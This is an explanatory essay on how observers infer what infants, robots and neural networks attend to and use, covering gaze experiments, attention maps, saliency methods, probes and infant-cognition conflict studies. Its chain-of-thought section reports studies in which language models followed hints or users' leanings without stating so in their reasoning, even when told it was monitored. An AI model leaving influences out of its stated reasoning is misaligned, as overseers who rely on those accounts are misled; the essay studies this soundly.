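In *Tutoring in adult-child interaction*, Pitsch, Vollmer and colleagues analysed videos of parents showing infants aged 8 to 11 months how to nest cups. In one, a father lifts the green cup, and his 8-month-old son's eyes begin to follow it 0.3 seconds later. The father holds the cup in the air until the boy is looking at it, then explains what he is going to do. When he lifts the yellow cup, the boy is looking elsewhere. The father stops, shakes the cup and calls the boy's name, and continues when the boy looks back. As he lifts the yellow cup again, the boy looks ahead to the blue cup, where the father then puts it. The father moves the last cup across in a low, direct path, much as he might for an adult.

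On this account, motionese is partly a response to what the infant is doing at that moment. To test this, Pitsch and colleagues divided 51 cup movements made by 17 parents into two groups. In 31 movements, the parent looked at the infant for more than a quarter of the movement. These lasted 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds for the others, and had longer paths and more pauses. But watching a child while aiming a cup is hard, so some parents may have been slow because they were not watching the cups.

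Parents used high, arching movements in 14 of the 15 cases in which they could see that the infant was not attending at the start. The infant then looked at the action in seven of those 14 cases, after an average of 0.8 seconds. There were too few low movements for comparison to tell how many of these infants would have looked anyway. Infants who were already attending kept attending to the action during five of ten high movements and two of three low ones.

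The videos also show how a parent can misjudge what an infant has seen. One mother glanced briefly at her daughter at the end of each movement or in the pause before the next. The girl watched the whole first movement, but after that she saw only the second cup dropping into place and her mother picking up the third, which happened to be about when her mother looked up. Every glance would have suggested that the girl was following. The mother was looking in the right place, but too rarely and at unrepresentative moments, and Pitsch and colleagues think she probably believed that her daughter had watched the entire demonstration.

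Even a parent who watches closely has to interpret what the infant does. Pitsch and colleagues found 20 occasions when an infant looked ahead to the next cup or the destination while the parent was watching. On 11 of these, the movement was almost over and the parent had no real chance to react. Twice an infant looked ahead during the pause between cups, and both times the parent made the next movement low, as if the infant had understood. Seven times an infant looked ahead while a cup was moving. The parent again made the next movement low after two of these, but in the other five raised the cup higher, either immediately or in the next movement, as if to win back the infant's attention.

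Parents responded to similar looks in opposite ways. Some may have been right about their own child, since a glance at the blue cup can mean that an infant knows what comes next or that it has lost interest in the hand. The videos do not show which, and Pitsch and colleagues do not claim that the infants learned anything.

### Teaching a robot that does not learn

Researchers can program a robot to look at random or to stare at one point, which they cannot ask an infant to do. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with little or no experience of robots to teach a full-size humanoid. They excluded one person who ignored the instructions, and each of the other 58 demonstrated eight everyday actions across a table. The movement itself mattered most in four of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, and the end state mattered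 in the other four, such as hanging up a telephone.

After each demonstration, the robot performed the action. For four of the eight actions, it copied the object's path, and for the other four, it moved the object in a straight line to the same end point. Participants could then demonstrate again as often as they liked.

Vollmer and colleagues gave each participant one of three kinds of robot gaze:

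- With social gaze, the robot followed the object with its eyes. If it was going to copy only the end point, it looked ahead to the destination after two seconds. It also looked at the teacher's face before and after its own attempt.
- With random gaze, it switched between the object, the start position, the end position, the teacher's face and the teacher's resting hand. The researchers took the timing and frequencies from recordings of children aged 12 to 24 months watching their parents.
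- With static gaze, it looked throughout at a point between the teacher's face and the table.

The first demonstration of each action, before the robot had attempted it, differed between the groups:

| Robot's gaze | Average speed of the teacher's movement (metres per second) | Average length of demonstration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.24 | 8.98 |
| Random | 0.28 | 8.89 |
| Static | 0.32 | 6.74 |

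Teachers moved significantly more slowly, and took longer, when the robot's gaze was social than when it was static. Parents make similar changes for infants. But speed did not differ significantly between social and random gaze (*p* = 0.22), and the demonstrations were almost equally long. Teachers may have responded mainly to the movement of the robot's eyes. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that even random gaze opens "a channel of communication".

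Teachers may still be able to distinguish attentive gaze from random gaze. With about 19 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in speed. Almost 90% of the random gaze also went to the object or to the places where it would start and finish, so only the timing was wrong. Looking somewhere irrelevant, such as the ceiling, might have had a very different effect.

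In *Robot feedback shapes the tutor's presentation*, Pitsch, Vollmer and Muehlig (2013) studied people showing a humanoid robot how to make a frog jump across a table. They found that teachers adjusted their pauses, speed and the height of their movements to the robot's gaze while demonstrating.

Teachers also demonstrated an action more times when the robot responded by copying only the end state (2.64 times on average) than when it copied the path (1.56 times). The difference was largest for actions such as wiping a window, which teachers showed 2.99 times if the robot went straight to the end point.

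For actions such as hanging up a telephone, Vollmer and colleagues expected teachers to repeat the demonstration more often when the robot reproduced every detail of the path, because it would have missed the point of the action. Instead, teachers repeated these actions more often when the robot copied only the end state, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this difference was significant. Teachers may have cared about the path, or they may have left unnecessary movements out of their demonstrations, so that copying the path looked sensible. Either way, the researchers' idea of a correct copy poorly predicted what teachers accepted as one.

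The robot had no learning program, so it did not learn from this teaching. The researchers had decided in advance how it would copy each action, and it copied the action the same way however often the teacher repeated it. Its controller relied on a motion-capture system that tracked the teacher's head and hands and a magnetic sensor that tracked the object, rather than on the robot's eyes, so the direction the robot faced did not affect how well it could replay the path. Participants did not know this, because the researchers had told them that the robot would try to replicate their movements.

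The participants had reasonable grounds for thinking that the robot was watching, and the information about the object did reach its controller. But they were wrong about how the information got there and whether the robot would retain any of it. Seeing a teacher slow down, repeat an action and adapt to the robot's gaze would therefore give an observer good evidence of what the teacher believed, but very little evidence of what the robot had taken in.

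### Feedback that depends on what the learner knows

A teacher can learn more from a robot's gaze if it depends on the state of the learning program. Vollmer and colleagues describe a simulated learner by Thomaz and colleagues that, before acting, looked at every object involved in the actions it was considering. When it was undecided between several actions, it looked for longer and took longer to act. During this delay, the teacher could mark an object on the screen to guide the next choice. A long look indicated uncertainty because the learner's designers had built it that way, whereas a long look from the humanoid with random gaze indicated nothing about learning. Even the simulated learner's gaze showed only which objects it was considering, not what it had noticed about them.

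Feedback that helps a robot learn may also mislead the person teaching it. Vollmer and colleagues propose that a robot could deliberately copy only the end state of an action, then see how the teacher responds. If the teacher repeats the action with larger or faster movements, the path probably matters. This could be an efficient way to discover what to imitate, since teachers reacted most strongly when the robot ignored an important path. But to the teacher, the robot would appear not to have noticed the path, when it had recorded the path and was testing whether it mattered.

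### Infants watching a robot

In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues, 2010), 18-month-olds watched a robot exchange gestures with an adult. When the robot later turned towards an object, these infants were more likely to look where it was facing than infants who had not seen such an exchange. Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that infants use a robot's interactions with other people as evidence that it can see.

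The adults in Thellman and Ziemke's study seemed to start by expecting the robot to see as humans do, then revise their expectations as they watched. The infants were less ready to follow the robot before they had seen it respond to someone. Responsiveness is a sensible clue, because a machine that reacts to a person at the right moments must usually be getting information about that person. That information may not come through its eyes, as the robot with the motion-capture system showed, and a robot performing a rehearsed routine could look just as responsive with its cameras off.

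## Records taken from inside the machine

The people who taught the humanoid robot could not tell that it was tracking the object with a magnetic sensor, but an engineer could have found this out by reading the robot's program. An engineer can also save the exact image that reached a camera, the action the program selected, and every number computed in between. The researchers who scanned 2-month-olds had to average thousands of comparisons to find a pattern, whereas an engineer can copy a robot's entire internal state at a single moment.

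However, most of these numbers have no labels. A neural network may contain billions of them, and nobody decided which of them, if any, would hold the colour of a cup. The engineer still needs a linking hypothesis to conclude from a summary of these numbers that the robot relied on colour.

### Logs of looking, actions and reward

The simplest record is a log of where the camera pointed, what the robot did and what reward it received. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, kept such logs for a simulated robot in the middle of a room. At each step the robot could turn left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees, or stay still. Each quarter of the room contained one or two plain spheres, and the robot could see only one quarter's spheres at a time. In one version, one sphere never moved, one went back and forth, and one moved at random. The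 last quarter showed "animate" behaviour, such as one sphere chasing another or a sphere hiding when the robot looked at it.

A neural network learned to predict how the spheres would move, and the robot's reward was a form of learning progress:

reward = error of the old network − error of the current network

The "old network" was a running average of past versions. After each update, each of its settings became 99.95% of its previous value plus 0.05% of the current network's value. For comparison, other robots got rewards for large prediction errors, novelty, disagreement among three prediction networks, or progress since the last update only, and another robot turned at random.

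Robots with the running-average reward watched the animate spheres much more than the other robots did, often in an early burst that faded as their predictions became accurate. The robots rewarded for errors fixated on the randomly moving spheres in tests with all eight animate behaviours. In a room with three random spheres and one animate behaviour, they predicted the animate behaviour worse by the end than the robot that turned at random. An observer who took long looking as a sign of learning would have wrongly concluded that these robots were learning well.

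Kim and colleagues then tested whether they could predict how well a robot would perform by the end of training. They divided final performance into three classes of equal size, so guessing would be right a third of the time. One statistical model used the share of time the robot had spent looking at the animate and random spheres in successive periods, and another used the robot's prediction errors so far. The model based on looking was more accurate until near the end of training, when the model based on errors overtook it.

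The researchers attribute the finding to the robot's reward, which early looking reveals and which shapes everything the robot looks at later. In 371 runs, the type of reward was strongly related to how much robots watched animate rather than random spheres, while the design of the prediction network made no significant difference. Because the finding comes from robots with different rewards, early looking might predict much less among robots with the same reward.

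A log of the camera's direction shows what the robot sampled. In this simulation it also shows what reached the learning program, because the researchers supplied the exact coordinates of every sphere in view. A real robot's vision software might miss an object that is in the picture. The reward log also records why the robot looked, which researchers who study infants cannot record directly, but the reward can be an inaccurate measure of learning. Some robots were rewarded for progress since the last update, but their old and current networks were often too similar for the difference to be useful. Their looking was mostly indistinguishable from random turning, although on average they learned to predict better than the random robot.

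### Attention weights

Many recent robot controllers are transformers, the type of neural network also used in language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or small patches of an image. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token *i* to token *j* is

weight(*i*, *j*) = e^(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ e^(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

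where *q*ᵢ is the query of token *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, *d* is the length of these lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens *m* that token *i* can draw on. The weights from each token add up to 1. The network multiplies every value by its weight, adds the results together and passes the sum on. An engineer can lay the weights over the camera image as a heatmap, which looks very much like a map of where the robot is attending.

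The weights describe how the network combines information it has sampled into a new internal state, so they bear on encoding. They can mislead even about that, because how much a patch contributes also depends on its value. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch showing the hand and 0.2 to a patch showing the cup. If the hand's value has a length of 0.1 and the cup's a length of 2, the hand contributes 0.08 and the cup 0.4. The heatmap would highlight the hand, although the cup contributed five times as much. Transformers also tend to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens whatever they contain, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this pattern in one language model to several interacting parts of the network, including how it represents a token's position.

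Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain what a network does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied older language networks and found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of which words mattered. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that read that John and Sandra had each travelled to the garden, and then had to answer where John went. When the experimenters moved the weight to a word irrelevant to the question, the answer hardly changed.

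Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation. The alternative weights did poorly in a simpler diagnostic model, so the original weights must have captured something useful about the task. The two findings are compatible, because weights can carry information about which words matter even if other weights would produce the same answer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

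Robotics researchers differ in how much they infer from the heatmaps. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps that give the background little weight and treats them as evidence of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) describes its own maps as a qualitative diagnostic, not a causal attribution. The second reading is safer because a small weight on the background in ordinary scenes does not show how the robot would behave if someone put a distracting object there.

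*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared attention maps with behaviour in two robot controllers, OpenVLA and π0.5, which receive camera images and a written instruction. In a simulated task, the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, and attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. Across ten tasks, the image patch with the most weight was on the robot or a relevant object about 96% of the time in OpenVLA and 63% of the time in π0.5. But when the researchers replaced the object named in an instruction, the robot often carried on much as before, so its attention had followed the familiar task rather than the instruction.

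To measure contributions more accurately, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, multiplied the attention weights by the values. In π0.5, the words of the instruction accounted for 26–28% of the measured contribution to the robot's actions in one set of simulated tasks, about 10% on a real robot, and less than 2% in another simulation. In one example, when the researchers changed the instruction from picking up tomato sauce to picking up BBQ sauce, the attention from the name of the requested object stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot still grasped it.

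### Gradient-based saliency maps

A gradient-based saliency map marks the parts of an input to which a network's output is most sensitive. The maps of the cup-nesting videos, by contrast, marked places that stood out regardless of what any learner did with them. To compute a gradient-based map, the engineer chooses an output, such as the score for grasping, and calculates how much it would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The calculation runs backwards through the network, like the one that adjusts the network's settings during training.

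*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, gives a simple case with two inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). If *w*₁ is 3 and *w*₂ is 0.1, the output is thirty times more sensitive to the first input.

Of the records an engineer can read passively, a gradient map comes closest to showing what the network used, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes to one particular input. Suppose a robot's grasping score is twice the redness of an object, up to a maximum of 1. At a redness of 0.9, the score is already at its maximum, so a slight change in redness has no effect and the gradient is zero. The map would leave the red area blank, even though the score would fall to zero without the red.

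A map can also look convincing for the wrong reason. People expect a network that recognises a cup to respond to the cup's outline, and some methods highlight outlines in almost any picture. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this:

- In the parameter randomisation test, the engineer replaces the trained network's settings with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and computes the map again. What the network learned is now gone, so a map that depended on it should change.
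- In the data randomisation test, the engineer trains a second network on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. This network can only memorise the labels, so its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct ones.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did badly because their maps barely depended on what the network had learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified did change when the network's settings were randomized.

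The tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the pictures. If each picture contains a single object, a map of what the trained network uses and a map of the outlines may look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with more than one object, where the task determined which one mattered. For example, one network had to name a shape and another had to name a digit in the same picture. Guided and ordinary backpropagation both passed, since their maps highlighted the object relevant to the task and differed from those of a random network. So the original tests may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation. Passing also doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on a network's training and still be wrong about what the network used.

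Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a new image classifier from its deepest layers to its shallowest changed its maps considerably. In robotics, *OGAM* (2026) combines gradients with attention weights to monitor a robot while it works. Each time the controller plans an action, the monitor gives more weight to the image patches that influence that action, then adds up the weight on each object. It can compare the share on the object named in the instruction with the largest share on any other object. This could help an operator even if the map is not a correct explanation, provided that shifts towards the wrong object tend to come before mistakes.

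### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a network's internal activity. In the simplest case it is linear, and an engineer who wanted to know whether a robot encodes the colour of a cup would build one as follows:

1. Run the robot many times with cups of different colours, saving a list of internal numbers *h* at each step along with the correct colour. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) does this for every layer of a robot controller.
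2. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* for each colour, so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high when the cup has that colour and low otherwise. The colour with the highest score is the probe's answer.
3. Test the probe on runs that it was not fitted to. *MotionMEM* (2026) divides the runs into five groups and predicts each group with a probe fitted on the other four. It keeps whole runs together, which matters because neighbouring moments in a run are so similar that a probe could otherwise score well by memorising them.

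If the probe succeeds, the internal activity contains information about colour, which is evidence that the robot encoded it. The robot may still never use it. To see why, suppose the internal state has just two numbers, *p* for the cup's position and *c* for its colour, with *c* equal to 1 for red and −1 for blue. The robot calculates its movement as

movement = 2*p* + 0*c*

A probe that reads *c* will name the colour correctly every time. But repainting the cup changes only *c*, which the robot multiplies by zero, so the movement stays the same. The probe has its own weights, which need not match those the rest of the network applies to the same numbers. Real networks can easily end up like this because training adjusts them to produce the right output and doesn't usually penalise them for keeping unneeded information.

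The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is a striking case. Each of ten simulated scenes contained six objects, and during training the robot had learned to pick up one of them. The researchers kept the scene the same but asked for another object that was also visible and within reach. They tested four controllers:

| Controller | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
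| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

The researchers also trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the original tasks from 98% to 65%, so the controllers were not simply ignoring language. In training, the scene had always indicated which object to pick up, so the robots could succeed without using the object's name.

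The probes, however, read the average activity at the tokens that held the instruction, where one would expect to find the name of the requested object. Their accuracy therefore shows only that the name survived processing, not that it reached the part of the network that produces movements. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) uses a more informative comparison. It fits a separate probe to every layer, both in the part that processes images and language and in the part that generates actions, and compares the best results from each. A lower result in the action part suggests that some information is lost before it reaches the action.

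A probe can also mislead observers about what a network encodes. If the red cup is always on the left, a probe that appears to read colour may be reading position. And if a linear probe fails, the network may still store the information in a more complicated form.

Some newer tools describe internal activity in words, without researchers having to choose a feature in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these tools on ordinary behaviour of language models. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers gave an AI agent transcripts of such behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also consult one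 of the tools predicted no more accurately than an agent with only the transcript.

The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but not the connection between the two. When an edit did change behaviour, one tool described the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and others tried to discover it. They may be better at revealing that something unusual is present than at showing what an ordinary answer depended on.

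### The system's own account

Unlike an infant, a language model can produce an explanation of what it relied on. Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this passage in the same way as its other output. The passage may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like direct evidence of what the model used.

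To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. Claude mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the rates on a harder set of questions were 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1, in relative terms.

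*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They acknowledged a user's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but "consistency" hints in only 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone reading only the answers would have missed most of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the answer diverged over the hint in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, ranging from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

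These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model can also work out the answer independently and mention the hint only as a final check. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a model that switches to the hinted answer and never mentions the hint has left out information the observer needed.

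An autonomous system gets much of its information from its own searches and files rather than from hints in a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model received evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or from a software tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. When a model followed the user's leanings, the researchers counted how often it had stated in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to them.

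All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool, although the text was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state it more often. The researchers wrote the tool requests, so the models did not choose what to look up, whereas a fully self-directed system would. Even so, the results suggest that stated reasons may be least complete for the kind of input such a system mostly gathers.

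Training can improve a model's account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a conversation would have changed their behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones on new cases, including the standard test with planted hints, which was not part of their training. They may have learned only which kinds of edit tend to matter, so the result doesn't show that they can observe their own workings. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, an observer who has access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

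## Experiments that change the available information

An observer can test whether a learner used a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the learner behaves differently. The observer can remove a cue, for example by painting every cup grey so that colour no longer distinguishes them. When two cues normally point to the same choice, the observer can set them in conflict, or hold one constant while varying the other. With a machine, the observer can also alter its internal state while leaving the scene unchanged. The result of a single intervention usually fits several explanations.

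### Colour or position?

In a hypothetical example, a robot learns to pick up a red cup and leave a blue one. The red cup is always on the left during training, so the robot may learn to choose red or to go left. Its success in training fits both rules equally well.

The engineer now runs 40 conflict trials, with the red cup on the right and the blue cup on the left. The lighting and the distance to the cups vary from trial to trial. After each trial the engineer restores the robot's saved state, so that it cannot learn from the test. The robot follows colour 31 times and position 9 times, a 77.5% preference for colour.

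If the robot had no preference, each trial would be like a coin toss. The probability of 31 or more choices of the red cup would be

*P* = Σ C(40, *k*) / 2⁴⁰, summed from *k* = 31 to 40, ≈ 0.00034

or about 1 in 2,900. Doubling this, because the engineer would have been just as interested in a preference for position, gives about 0.0007. The 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from roughly 62% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the scene had been identical every time and the program contained no randomness, the robot would have done the same thing 40 times, and the engineer would really have had one trial.

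The robot was therefore not choosing at random, and it was not simply going left. Several other explanations remain possible:

- It may respond to something else about the red cup, such as its brightness.
- It may avoid blue instead of seeking red.
- It may go right whenever the scene looks different from training. The red cup was on the right in every conflict trial, so this rule would look much like following colour.
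- It may use colour on 55% of trials and guess on the rest. Half of the guesses would land on the red cup, which gives 55% + 22.5% = 77.5%. The nine choices of the left cup would then be bad guesses, and position would play no part.
- It may use colour when it sees the cups clearly and fall back on position when it does not.

Two more tests would distinguish between most of these. In one, both cups are the same grey. In the other, the red cup is on the right and a green cup of the same brightness is on the left.

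| What the robot does | Two grey cups | Red on the right, green on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks red, otherwise guesses | No preference | Mostly red |
| Seeks red, otherwise goes left | Mostly left | Mostly red |
| Goes by brightness | No preference | No preference |
| Avoids blue | No preference | No preference |
| Goes right when the scene looks unusual | Mostly right | Mostly red |

A robot that shows no preference in either test could be choosing by brightness or avoiding blue. To tell which, the engineer would need to offer it a blue cup and a green cup of equal brightness. Some other rule could always produce the same choices, so in practice the engineer stops testing when the remaining rules are too contrived to take seriously.

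The conflict trials also cannot show that the robot is unable to use position. A robot that followed colour on all 40 trials might still go left every time both cups were grey. Researchers who study infants have also had to distinguish the cues a learner prefers from those it can use.

### Number or total area?

In 1980 Starkey and Cooper showed infants aged 4 to 7 months two dots until they lost interest, and found that they then looked longer at three. Other experiments with small sets gave similar results, and many researchers concluded that infants notice how many things they see. But the dots were all the same size, so three dots also had 50% more total area and outline than two.

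Clearfield and Mix (1999), in *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants’ Discrimination of Small Visual Sets*, put number in conflict with contour length, the sum of the perimeters. They habituated 16 infants aged 6 to 8 months to two or three black squares. An infant who had habituated to two squares saw these displays:

| Display | Squares | Total contour | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | 2 | 16 cm | 8 cm² |
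| Test with new contour | 2 | 24 cm | 18 cm² |
| Test with new number | 3 | 16 cm | 5.3 cm² |

The infants' looking time rose again when the contour changed, but did not rise significantly when the number changed. Thirteen of the 16 infants looked longer at the new contour. Clearfield and Mix could not say whether the other three had really responded to number, because each infant had too few trials.

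As the table shows, they did not separate contour from area. The display that infants preferred had gained 10 cm² of area, while the one with an extra square had lost less than 3 cm². Feigenson, Carey and Spelke (2002) point this out in *Infants' Discrimination of Number vs. Continuous Extent* and add that infants might have noticed both changes but responded only to the more striking one. Their seven experiments tested the possibilities in turn. The first three used Lego animals, and the large animals had about twice the front area of the small ones.

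The first experiment confirmed the usual result. Infants of about 7 months who had habituated to one large animal looked longer at two large animals, which were new in both number and area, than at one. In the second experiment, infants habituated to one large animal and then saw either one small animal, which halved the area, or two small animals, which kept the area the same but doubled the number. They looked longer at the single small animal. The change in toy size cannot explain this, because the toys were smaller in both displays.

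The third experiment tested whether a response to area had hidden a weaker response to number. Some infants habituated to one medium-sized animal with a front area of about 59 cm², then saw either one small animal (39 cm²) or two (78 cm² in total). The area changed by about 20 cm² either way, so only the change in number could lead infants to look longer at the pair. The 16 infants did not look longer at displays with a new number, and if anything they looked longer at those with the familiar number. However, their looking did not recover for any of the displays, although all of them were new in area. Feigenson and colleagues think that the change in area was too small to interest the infants. The change in number could also have been too small, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the second.

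The researchers therefore tried to make number more noticeable. In the fourth experiment, the toys were now foam blocks with faces, and they varied in size during habituation so that only their number stayed the same. In the last two experiments, infants watched one toy go behind a screen to join another, then saw either one or two toys when the screen came down. Infants did not respond to number in any experiment that controlled for area.

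Results with larger sets suggest the opposite. In an experiment by Starr and Brannon (2015), reported in *Evidence against continuous variables driving numerical discrimination in infancy*, 7-month-olds saw two streams of pictures side by side. The number of items kept changing in one stream, and the total area of the items kept changing in the other. Infants preferred the stream with changing number, and area had to change tenfold to hold their attention as effectively as a threefold change in number did.

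Starr and Brannon tested contour alone, using irregular shapes whose outlines could lengthen without changing their area. When the contour of ten such shapes changed threefold, 12 of 16 infants looked longer at the changing stream than at a constant one. When it changed twofold, only 12 of 26 did, although infants of this age can detect a twofold change in number. This suggests that infants detect number more easily than contour in large sets. But the evidence is indirect, and their scores for threefold changes in number and in contour did not differ significantly. Starr and Brannon also report that another team tried to replicate Clearfield and Mix's result with small sets and found that infants looked longer after a change in either number or contour.

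So the original finding, that infants look longer at three dots after seeing two, does not show that they noticed the number. With sets of one to three objects, area or outline seems to influence infants more than number does, though the failed replication makes it doubtful that they ignore number altogether. With larger sets, they clearly can use number. A conflict experiment that used only small sets, or only large ones, would have produced a definite result that did not hold for the other size.

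### Helping or bouncing?

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants of 6 and 10 months prefer characters who help others. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes what the infants saw. A wooden circle with eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up a steep hill and slid back. On its third attempt, either a helper pushed it to the top from below or a hinderer pushed it down from above. Once infants had habituated to these scenes, an experimenter offered them the two characters, and most reached for the helper.

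To test whether infants simply like things that go up, the researchers ran a control condition in which the climber was a block without eyes that never moved by itself. Infants then reached equally often for the character that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down.

There was another difference between the events, however. When the climber reached the top, it bounced up and down as if it were pleased. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suspected that infants liked the bouncing and chose whichever character they associated with it. They staged the show for three groups of 16 infants aged 10 months:

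| Where the climber bounced | Chose the helper | Chose the hinderer |
|---|---|---|
| At the top, after the helper's push | 12 | 4 |
| At the bottom, after the hinderer's push | 4 | 12 |
| In both places | 8 | 8 |

Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which gave a probability of 0.038 for each 12-to-4 split. Two-tailed tests would give 0.077, above the usual threshold. But if we combine the first two groups, 24 of 32 infants chose the character that went with the bounce, which has a two-tailed probability of 0.007. In another experiment, without bouncing, seven of eight infants chose a neutral character, which never touched the climber, over the helper. Scarf and colleagues concluded that infants dislike collisions and like bouncing.

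Hamlin and her colleagues replied that this puppet show differed from theirs in more than the bounce. They had fixed their climber's pupils so that it looked uphill, but the new climber's pupils were loose, and gravity pulled them towards the bottom of the hill. The new climber also moved equally fast in both directions, without slowing down as though struggling, and it kept going up between the helper's pushes. Infants might not have understood that it was trying to reach the top. If so, they would not have seen either character as helping or hindering, and they may have relied on the bounce because they had no other basis for choosing.

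Hamlin then tested infants aged 6 to 11 months with films of both shows and with two new films in which the climber moved up and down the hill in the same way.

| Film | Climber's eyes | Bounce at the top | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original show | Fixed uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf and colleagues' show | Loose | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New film | Fixed uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New film | Loose | Yes | 12 of 25 |

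Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced, and had no clear preference when its eyes were loose. This is good evidence that bouncing isn't the whole explanation. It is less conclusive about helping, because infants might like to see something move in the direction it is looking without thinking it has a goal. The difference between the two new films was also only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

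This argument assumed that infants prefer the helper in the original show. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone tested 32 infants with animated films, after taking detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium then attempted a much larger replication, with Hamlin among its leaders. ManyBabies says it planned to use a filmed version of the original puppet show, as Hamlin had in 2015.

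In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and kept data from 567. When the climber had a goal, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance, and the difference between them was not significant.

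These percentages are consistent with 187 of 379 infants and 105 of 188. The first count would give a confidence interval of about 44% to 54% for the share choosing the helper, far below the 83% in Hamlin's film of the original show. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, develops later, or does not exist. Infants may still prefer helpers under other conditions. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked longer at a helper in a different story, about a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

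Scarf and Hamlin both designed sensible interventions to find out why infants chose the helper. But their groups had only 16 to 25 infants, so they may have been explaining a preference that this show does not reliably produce. An observer should confirm that an effect appears without any intervention before testing which cue causes it.

### Shortcuts and altered games

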